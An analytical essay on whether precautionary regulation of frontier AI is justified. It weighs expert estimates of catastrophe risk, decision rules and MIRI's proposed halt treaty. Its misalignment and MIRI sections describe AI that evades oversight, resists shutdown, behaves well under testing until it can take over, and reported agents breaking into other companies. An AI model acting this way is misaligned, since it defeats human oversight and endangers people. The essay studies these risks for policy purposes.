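# Precautionary regulation of frontier AI: weighing the risk of extinction against the benefits lost by delay

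## What is at stake if AI goes ahead and what is lost if it waits

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead that work. If they continue, they may reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has shown whether superintelligence would be safe or disastrous. Precautionary regulation restricts a technology before anyone has proved that it is harmful.

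In its simplest form, the decision has three options: go ahead now, go ahead later after more safety work, or never go ahead. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom concedes that real development may have no single launch day, since systems can arrive in steps and spread gradually through the economy, but the simplified version makes the downside of each option easy to see. Going ahead now exposes everyone to whatever danger the systems carry. Waiting means that people whom AI might have helped die or stay ill in the meantime. Never going ahead gives up the benefits for good and leaves people facing wars, pandemics and other dangers that AI might have helped with.

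The hoped-for benefits of AI are very large. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) mentions nearly free clean energy, economic abundance and cures for cancer. Bostrom goes further and expects therapies that would return old people to youthful health.

*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, September 2026) described executives and researchers who increasingly doubt that they can safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to do it for them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a departure from the company and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives.

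### Two routes to catastrophe

Experts who fear an AI catastrophe generally have two routes in mind, as Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. One is deliberate misuse, in which people use powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to make biological or chemical agents or to attack infrastructure on a large scale. The other is loss of control over the AI itself.

Humans could lose control of an AI system because developers train models instead of writing out their goals, and training can leave a model with aims that its developers did not intend. Researchers call this misalignment. The economist Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the danger rises with capability, because a more capable model is both more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape human control. Such a system might copy itself, evade oversight and resist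 shutdown. If AI systems also build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, change could come faster than people can follow.

Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, and then points to AI agents that had already acted autonomously and maliciously.

Misuse and misalignment call for somewhat different rules. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions and access to the model, so limiting who may use it can help. A misaligned system could cause trouble inside the company training it before its release, so limits on release could come too late.

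Either route could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but have no say in what happens to them. The catastrophe probability is the chance that developing or launching a given AI system ends that way. AI researchers often call it "p(doom)", though some use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that leaves everyone alive.

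### How likely a catastrophe is

No experiment can measure the probability of catastrophe, so the figures below are judgements, and individual judgements range from almost zero to almost one. Scribner's collection runs from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.99 percent, to Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. It also includes Elon Musk at around 20 percent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 percent, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, at 10 to 20 percent. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

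Some people who work at the laboratories, or recently left them, give higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, states a personal belief that there is about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI (Irving (2026), *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Neel Nanda of DeepMind told reporters that the chance of extinction was at least 10 percent and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all*, cites a reported estimate of 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so it does not predict what will happen if governments act.

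Surveys are more representative than estimates volunteered to journalists, but only up to a point. In the best-known survey, which covered 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports these results next to those from an audience at Harvard that had come to hear about the subject. Before the event started, that audience gave a mean of 50.5 percent on a nearly identical question. Two years of AI progress and the small change of wording may explain some of the gap, but much of it is probably due to the kind of people who attend such an event.

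For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 22 people, some chosen because they were worried about AI and others because they were sceptical. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), put it at 0.12 percent, less than a hundredth of the worried group's estimate.

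The same institute now runs LEAP, a standing panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and strong forecasters. Its forecasts are newer and more useful because they separate slow AI progress from fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put that chance at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures were 5 percent and 10 percent. In the fast scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15 percent by 2100, so AI accounted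 for most of the risk.

The experts' 10 percent figure is for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so their figure for sudden extinction would have to be lower. But the 10 percent leaves out futures in which AI takes control and few people die. It cannot be used directly as the catastrophe probability, though it does show that a broad panel, not chosen for its members' fears about AI, takes the danger seriously. The panel also expected about five times as much danger if progress is fast. Its optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

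Two other recent surveys are harder to use. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 areas of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. One of the 18 was false information, at 12.8 percent, so "catastrophic" presumably covers much that falls well short of extinction. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* surveyed people who work in national security, and its most interesting result concerns a threshold rather than a probability. Respondents named the level of catastrophe risk at which they would stop supporting a push for American leadership in AI, and 61 percent thought the actual risk was already at or above that level.

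Any calculation needs an estimate of the risk, and analysts choose very different ones. Jones uses a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next decade or so as a deliberately conservative baseline. Gan uses a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control if development runs at full speed, an estimate taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That estimate covers only 18 months, from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

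### Deaths from everything else

The other baseline quantity, background mortality, is far less controversial. It is the yearly chance of dying from causes other than AI. Bostrom uses a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 percent of everyone alive. This is an average, and a person of 85 faces a much higher chance than a person of 20.

The 62 million figure is best understood as the most deaths that an earlier arrival of AI could prevent in any one year at present rates. A year's delay would forgo that full benefit only if AI abolished death on the day it arrived. The LEAP panel expects much less from rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a forecast of over a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine cannot currently eradicate,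 and a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

### Weighing one against the other

The usual way to compare a certain loss with an uncertain one is by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's size multiplied by its probability. In an example with invented numbers, a system launched today has a 2 percent chance of killing all eight billion people alive, or 160 million expected deaths. A year of safety work would cut the chance to 1 percent, or 80 million expected deaths. But a working system would have prevented half of that year's 62 million ordinary deaths, so waiting adds another 31 million. The total is then 111 million, which is less than 160 million, so waiting is better.

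If the year of safety work instead cuts the chance only to 1.8 percent, the expected deaths from AI are 144 million. Adding the 31 million brings the total to 175 million, so going ahead is better. The two cases differ only in safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research, or time for it, lowers the probability of catastrophe.

This arithmetic counts the deaths of a child and a 90-year-old as equal, although the child loses many more years. It also treats a 2 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 160 million people. Many people reject that equivalence, and some versions of the precautionary principle offer an alternative rule.

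The calculation also depends on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad only because of what it does to people who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone now chooses, so the calculation above counts the right people. An impersonal view also counts the loss of possible future lives or of humanity itself. On that view, 160 million is far too low an estimate of the expected loss from launching today, because a 2 percent chance of extinction is also a 2 percent chance that no later generations will live.

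Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Economists discount for several reasons, but the relevant one here is pure time preference, which means caring less about what happens further in the future. Bostrom models the chance of dying before the benefit arrives separately, so that it is not counted twice. At a rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year of life today. Without discounting, 1,000 more years of life are worth 25 times as much as 40 more years, but at 3 percent the 1,000 years are worth only about 33 present years and the 40 years about 23.

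Discounting usually weakens the case for launching superintelligence early, because most of what a successful launch might give people lies far in the future, while the risk of dying in a failed one comes soon. But Bostrom finds that discounting can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better and not merely longer, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon. Jones discounts at only about 1 percent a year, which takes roughly a tenth off the value of something ten years away. Jones's baseline also gives no weight to future generations, so it is in effect a person-affecting calculation.

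### What regulators could require

"Precautionary regulation" covers measures that differ enormously in price, and whether it is justified has a different answer for each of them. Someone who puts the catastrophe probability at 1 percent could sensibly oppose a worldwide stop and still want outsiders to test every new model. In rough order of cost, the measures are these:

1. Disclosure and testing. Developers publish what they know about the dangers of their systems and let outsiders examine them. Development carries on, perhaps with short waits before release.
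2. Moderate safety investment. Developers devote much more money, staff and computing power to safety while development continues. In Gan's scenario a company at full speed spends half its computing power on making AI more capable and 5 percent on safety. A "safety floor" would raise the 5 percent by taking computing power from customers and leave the other half alone.
3. Pacing, which regulates how fast capabilities grow without stopping them altogether. One example from the AI Futures Project reserves 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves only 5 percent for building stronger systems. Another caps the existential risk that each company may impose at 1 percent a month, with third-party assessors as judges. Even that cap is not very strict, since 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year.
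4. A pause, which is a time-limited stop on developing more capable AI. Customers could keep using the models that already exist, and in one version the computing power that the pause frees goes into safety research.
5. A halt, which has no fixed end and which governments would lift only when someone had shown that going further was safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the position that stopping the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

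The order of these measures can change, because the benefits lost to a measure can depend on facts that nobody knows when the rule is written. In Gan's analysis of the monthly risk cap, a company can meet a strict cap with little delay if safety research is productive. If the research is unproductive, the same cap can hold development back for years, so a measure that seemed only to pace development ends up losing as much as a long pause.

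## The precautionary principle and what it says about AI

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it will happen. A forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, appeared in German environmental policy in the mid-1970s, and versions of the principle have since entered at least fourteen international documents. Much of its appeal comes from cases like asbestos, where governments waited for proof of a link to lung disease and the proof came too late for many people. The versions differ so much that a person can consistently accept one and reject another, and they lead to very different policies for AI.

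### From Rio to Brussels

The mildest well-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, a government facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as its reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The principle rules out little else, so a government could still study a pesticide and decide that a ban would cost too much. If the same rule covered AI, a minister could not refuse to regulate merely because nobody has proved that superintelligence would be dangerous, but could still reject a measure that was not worth its cost.

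In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a much stronger version at Wingspread in Racine, Wisconsin, at a meeting convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN). Their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, not just serious or irreversible damage. It says that people *should* take precautions, whereas the Rio text only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for postponing them. It also puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

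The Wingspread rule would require a frontier AI company to show that a new system is safe before going ahead with it. How demanding this is depends on what evidence counts as enough. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, points out that American drug regulation already puts such a burden on developers. New medicines still reach patients because there is an agreed series of laboratory tests and supervised trials that a drug can pass. No such series exists for superintelligence, so the rule, applied strictly, would amount to a halt.

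The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) lies between the two. Officials must first identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as fully as the data allow. If the risk is still uncertain, they may take precautions, but these must be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures in similar areas, and open to review as the science develops. They must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The Commission rejects zero risk as a goal. It counts funding research or informing the public as possible precautions, and it accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only response available. A regulator may shift the burden of proof to the producer in a particular case but not as a general rule.

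The Commission also gives the protection of health more weight than economic considerations. This usually favours restriction in disputes over pesticides or food additives, where the conflict is mostly between health and industry's profits. Restricting AI may protect health but may also delay treatments, so this provision does little to settle whether to restrict it.

The legal scholar Richard Stewart sorts versions of the precautionary principle by what they require of regulators. The mildest allows regulation despite uncertainty. A stricter version keeps an activity some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires the best available technology unless supporters of the activity can show that it presents no appreciable risk. The strictest prohibits the activity unless its supporters can show the same thing. For AI, the equivalents would be mandatory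 testing, a cap on capabilities, a duty to use the best known safety methods, and a halt.

### Sunstein's objection

Stewart's list appears in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the best-known attack on the principle, by another legal scholar, Cass Sunstein. Sunstein objects only to the strong version, not the mild ones, and takes it to demand regulation of any possible threat to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Sunstein's objection is that this rule gives no direction at all, whereas the usual complaint is that it is too strict. It gives no direction because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or safety, so a rule against creating possible risks forbids any level of regulation, including none.

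If regulators apply the strong precautionary principle evenly, they can neither let a company build a stronger AI system nor forbid it. Letting the company build it may allow a catastrophe, while forbidding it gives up the cures and the protection from other dangers that the system might have brought. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, reviews this argument and concludes that the principle helps little with AI because nobody knows enough to judge which loss would be worse.

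Sunstein also explains why so many people think the strong principle guides them. They look at some risks and overlook others. People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, tend to trust nature over new technology, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. These tendencies probably affect how people think about AI. For example, if a patient dies of a disease that faster AI development would have made curable a year earlier, neither the patient nor the family will ever know it.

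Psychology can also lead to too little precaution. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein points out that people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a true catastrophe is, and that politicians may put off precautions with immediate costs and much later benefits. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so it comes to mind less easily than a plane crash. I see no way to determine the net effect of the biases on each side, so it is better to examine the structure of the argument.

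Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein's version is a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the objection assumes that any risk triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. Most formulations have a higher threshold. If the threshold for AI is human extinction, a regulator can restrict development without violating the principle, because a year's delay would result in many deaths but not extinction.

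This reply works better for a pause than for a permanent halt. A permanent halt might prevent humanity from achieving most of its potential, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Without advanced AI, humanity could also go extinct from something that AI would have prevented. So even a precautionary principle reserved for existential risks can forbid both developing advanced AI and permanently halting its development.

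Critics complain instead that the mild version is empty. Sunstein calls it a truism, but a useful one, since nearly a fifth of Americans in one poll opposed any costly step on global warming until people were sure that it was a problem. The truism has opponents in AI policy too. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) disagrees with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*. They start from a presumption of liberty and, on Tokson's account, want policymakers to disregard catastrophic AI risks because nobody can quantify them. Tokson answers that governments have long acted on risks they could only estimate, including climate change and pandemics, an answer that Principle 15 is enough to support.

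### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

To get more guidance from the principle while avoiding Sunstein's objection, philosophers have turned to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin can be used to rank options even when all of them are risky, and it needs no probabilities. This makes it attractive under Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is.

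The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the maximin rule with a choice between two options. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the odds would take the second. But maximin is a poor rule for everyday use. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

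Gardiner therefore limits the rule to special circumstances, with conditions adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that nobody could accept.
4. The threats are realistic.

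AI comes close to meeting the condition that reliable probabilities are unavailable. Estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's worried experts and its sceptics differed by a factor of more than a hundred, and Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, deny that such uncertainty exists, because people's choices always reveal some implicit probability. Sunstein replies that dogs also make choices, and that a probability inferred from a person's behaviour may not be a guide to what that person should do.

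Still, Sunstein accepts that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can often put bounds on a probability. Those bounds allow a break-even calculation. If a year's delay causes 31 million deaths, as in the earlier invented example, and only the eight billion people now alive count, the delay breaks even if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points. A regulator can ask whether a year of safety work would achieve that without knowing whether the risk starts at 2 percent or 20. For someone who accepts the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent, the delay would not be worthwhile even if the safety work removed all of the risk.

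Extinction easily satisfies the condition about unacceptable outcomes. But maximin is also supposed to secure a minimum that people can live with, and a halt does not guarantee one. If an engineered pandemic could wipe out humanity in a world without advanced AI, then extinction is the worst outcome of both halting and going ahead, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A supporter of the halt would have to argue that extinction by other means is too unlikely to count, which relies on the probabilities that maximin is meant to avoid.

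As for realism, a threat can be credible without being likely. Tokson looks for precedents for each step towards an AI catastrophe: machines that already outperform people in narrow fields, systems that have pursued goals their designers did not intend, and species that died out after a more capable one arrived. None of these precedents closely matches an AI catastrophe, but together with the estimates of expert panels they are enough to make the threat credible. Tokson also proposes multiplying the probabilities of the steps to estimate the overall risk. But if this gives a usable estimate, it weakens the case for maximin, which was meant for situations where no such estimate is available.

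The remaining condition, that people care little about the gains they might forgo, is the hardest for AI to meet. Gardiner thinks climate change meets it, because the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable for the world economy. With AI, most people care more than a little about what they might gain. Sunstein uses AI as an example of this problem, writing that eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

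One way around this problem is to reinterpret the condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Jonathan Aldred under which the condition is met if some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. People who think of extinction this way can ignore the size of the benefits. But they must then refuse even a tiny credible chance of extinction, however large the benefit, and I doubt many would.

 

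Another argument is that a pause only postpones the gains. A few years' wait is a small loss for humanity over several centuries, so the condition in Gardiner's rule is nearly met. But a person of 85 may lose everything AI had to offer by waiting that long. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on whose gains count, and the rule does not settle that.

### Three rules, three policies

Minimax regret, like maximin, works without probabilities. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result any option would have brought in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

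The numbers in the table below are invented. Zero stands for life continuing without more advanced AI, 100 for the full benefits arriving immediately, and −100 for extinction. If AI is safe, a pause scores 80, because some people die before the benefits arrive. If AI is dangerous, going ahead now kills everyone. Pausing first lets researchers contain the danger, but a serious accident still happens, so that outcome scores −20.

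| Policy | If AI is safe | If AI is dangerous | Worst outcome | Expected value at a 10% chance of danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 100 | −100 | −100 | **80** | 100 |
| Pause, then go ahead | 80 | −20 | −20 | 70 | **20** |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 100 |

Someone who follows maximin halts, because halting can't lead to an outcome worse than zero. Someone who maximises expected value goes ahead now. Someone who follows minimax regret chooses the pause, because it never falls more than 20 short of the best choice, while going ahead falls 100 short if AI is dangerous and halting falls 100 short if AI is safe.

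Expected value is sensitive to the inputs. With these payoffs, pausing has a higher expected value than going ahead once the chance of danger passes 20 percent. If extinction counts as −1,000 instead of −100, because future generations matter too, that threshold falls to 2 percent. The other two rules lead to the same choices as before in both cases.

Maximin has a different weakness, which is that a single extra scenario can overturn its recommendation, however unlikely that scenario is, as long as it is credible at all. Suppose we add the possibility that AI is safe and a pandemic will kill everyone unless advanced AI is there to help. In that scenario, going ahead still brings 100 and pausing 80, but halting now brings −100. The worst outcome of halting is then as bad as the worst outcome of going ahead, so maximin recommends the pause instead.

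Some defenders of precaution prefer minimax regret because it counts forgone benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that precaution means avoiding the worst cases, so maximin is the more faithful rule. Minimax regret also requires more information than maximin, which needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. To compare regrets, someone must say how many years of delayed cures are as bad as an extinction.

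*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a middle course between maximin and expected value. It bases the precautionary principle on risk aversion rather than missing probabilities, and allows bad outcomes extra weight without making them the only consideration. In the example, a cautious person might treat the 10 percent danger as if it were 25 percent. Going ahead would then score 50 and pausing 55, so the person would choose to pause. But the example doesn't determine how cautious the person should be.

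### Sunstein's later defence of maximin

Sunstein has come to defend maximin for some catastrophes. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls it a "terrible idea" for regulation in general but finds it attractive in four situations. In two of them, the worst case is so bad, given its probability, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify eliminating it anyway, so maximin adds nothing. In one of the other two, very bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones, and in the other, nobody can assign probabilities.

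Even there, Sunstein would have regulators ask, before they use the rule, how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much they lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. If one option has a terrible downside and no great advantage, they can reject it. If two options have similar downsides and one has a far better upside, they should choose that one. Sunstein warns in particular about technologies that offer "miracles", extraordinary gains of low or unknown probability that are the mirror image of the worst case.

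AI's worst case is worse than almost any other, and its possible benefits are extraordinary, so the two answers conflict over a proposed halt. Less drastic measures, such as outside testing or moderate safety investment, involve much smaller losses but do not eliminate the worst case. A company that passes every test might still lose control of its system. Extinction therefore remains the worst outcome with or without the tests, and strict maximin gives no reason to prefer having them.

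Tokson's argument runs into this difficulty. Tokson presents AI as a prime case for maximin, then welcomes California's SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction. The bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers. Those requirements might have made a catastrophe less likely, which is a good reason to support them, but maximin compares only worst cases, regardless of their probability. Tokson also allows that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it impedes outweigh the harms. That concession turns the argument into a comparison of costs and benefits under poor information.

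Tokson's premise about expert opinion is also doubtful. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent probability of extinction or something equivalent, but the median answer to the 2023 survey question reported earlier was 5 percent. The case for acting before there is proof does not depend on the higher figure.

### Bengio's appeal to caution

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, appeals to the principle more broadly in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He writes that nobody knows how to get an AI to behave as intended once it matches or exceeds human experts, and he asks for very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, a demand that resembles the Wingspread burden of proof. He also holds that scientific decision theory, applied to so much uncertainty, "leads to the precautionary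 principle".

This is too quick, since three reasonable-looking rules applied to the payoff table lead to three different policies. Bengio's more detailed argument is better. He weighs a doubling of life expectancy against the chance that everyone dies or loses their freedom, and concludes that finding the cure for cancer "a bit later" is acceptable for the sake of safety. Many people would agree if "a bit" means two years and the danger is 10 percent, but fewer would if it means 40 years and the danger is 0.1 percent. Like any such comparison, Bengio's depends on estimates of the risk and of how much the delay would reduce it.

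### One release or the whole series

People who agree on a threshold for precaution can still disagree about what to measure against it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises this problem in a reply to Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who had described several "survival stories", or ways humanity might escape destruction by AI. In one, societies ban dangerous AI research. Vredenburgh doubts that careful reflection on the precautionary principle would bring about such a ban.

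Each new system may add very little danger. Suppose that each of 100 successive systems carries a 0.1 percent chance of extinction. A regulator who judges them one at a time sees a tiny risk and a substantial benefit in each, and approves them all. But the risk from the whole series is about 9.5 percent, which would alarm almost anyone. The precautionary principle does not specify whether to judge each release or the whole series, and the two approaches lead to opposite decisions. Vredenburgh expects politicians to focus on the short term, as they have with climate change.

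A regulator could respond by setting a limit on total risk and counting each release against it, much as the monthly risk cap described earlier does for a company's activities. That would remove the temptation to treat the risk of each release as negligible. But it requires numerical estimates of small risks, and someone still has to choose the limit.

Vredenburgh distinguishes a sudden catastrophe from one that builds up as AI spreads through banks, governments and armies and makes them more fragile. The gradual kind may happen without any single system ever looking dangerous. Vredenburgh compares it to a financial crisis, in which banks weaken for years before a shock brings them down, and suggests stress tests like those central banks now use. These would examine how well institutions cope with failures, which approving individual models would not do.

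### What AEI would regulate instead

AEI objects more to the legal form that caution takes than to caution itself. The European Union's AI Act sorts applications by expected risk and requires high-risk ones to be tested and approved before they reach the market. AEI argues that such frameworks were developed around older "big data" systems and do not suit generative models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It prefers case-based rules for particular applications.

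Case-based rules may well be better for a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, where a regulator can examine what the system does and who it might harm. They do little about loss of control, which could begin before there is any application to regulate. They also tend to improve as society learns from failures, and society cannot learn from its own extinction. AEI's criticism is therefore a reason to design precautions around the development of frontier models, at least where the concern is an existential catastrophe, rather than to do without them.

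### How strict a precaution should be

The Rio version of the precautionary principle is enough by itself to establish that governments do not need proof of harm before they act, and none of Sunstein's objections refute it. Anyone who opposes a rule on frontier AI therefore needs a reason other than the absence of proof, such as that the danger is too small, that the rule would not reduce it, or that the benefits lost would be too great.

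Sunstein suggests matching the strictness of the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm supports more research, somewhat stronger evidence supports public disclosure, and still stronger evidence supports regulatory controls. This is sensible for most hazards, because the evidence usually grows before the damage becomes irreversible. With superintelligence, the clearest evidence might arrive too late to use, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence than usual. That reason does not settle whether a regulator should require tests, slow development or stop it. People who accept Principle 15 can still disagree about all three options if they hold different views of safety productivity.

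## The case for halting frontier development

The best-known advocates of a halt are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked for two decades on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods and understanding.

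If advocates of a halt are right that superintelligence would kill everyone, halting development gives up very little. A patient hoping for a cancer cure would gain nothing from an earlier launch, because they would die too. People would still lose the benefits of systems stronger than today's but weaker than superintelligence, though that loss is small compared with human extinction.

Bostrom notes that the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no end date, but that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. MIRI's researchers write in *The Problem* that they could easily see alignment taking several generations of work, so the wait could be very long.

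### Why they expect extinction

The argument starts from misalignment, in which training leaves a model with aims its developers did not intend. Nobody can tell from a model's billions of internal numbers what it will aim at in new circumstances. MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and left them with a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste helped them pass on their genes until people invented junk food. In the same way, MIRI expects training to give an AI aims that serve its developers' purposes at first but stop doing so as the system grows more capable.

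A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be deadly even without malice. The chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A system indifferent to people would therefore have reason to use up the resources they need to live, resist being shut down, and stop them from building a rival. MIRI's lower limit for such a system's abilities is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans, or about 200 years of thinking a week. MIRI concedes that experiments and construction would slow the system down but still expects it to win any conflict. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

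There would also be no second try. Engineers usually make a new technology work by letting it fail and fixing it, but they cannot do that if the first serious failure kills them. Testing helps less than it seems to, because an AI may behave differently once it is able to take over, and one with bad aims could behave well until then. MIRI compares this to trying to learn whether a candidate for high office would abuse power by watching them play a board game.

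Developers cannot plan to stop just before AI becomes dangerous, because they cannot predict what a new model will be able to do. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point out that Anthropic "stumbled upon" hacking ability at the level of a nation state in its Mythos model. They also report that OpenAI agents got onto the internet in May 2026 and were breaking into other companies by July, and that OpenAI gave no public account until the end of that month. These incidents are good evidence that developers notice dangerous abilities late, but weaker evidence that there will be no chance to try again after a failure, since everyone survived and investigators could study what had gone wrong. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another such warning.

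MIRI thinks the halt has to cover the whole world, rather than only the United States and a few allied countries. A nuclear weapon gives the country that builds it an advantage over its rivals, but a misaligned superintelligence would destroy the country that built it along with those rivals, whether that country was a democracy or a dictatorship. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything less than an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

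### What the draft agreement would limit

Yudkowsky and Soares's book came with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under this agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and initially form its Executive Council. The coalition would postpone superintelligence for as long as safety required, potentially for decades.

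The agreement would limit research into better algorithms. It would also limit the computing power used for training, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only methods from an approved list |
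| Over 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Over 10²³ operations of further training on a model that already exists | Banned |

Sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Companies had already gone well past both. By August 2025, between 50 and 100 models had crossed the upper threshold, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then near the state of the art, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using these models, and the coalition could make exceptions for technologies such as self-driving cars and medical tools. The drafters admit the agreement would still mean losing some benefits.

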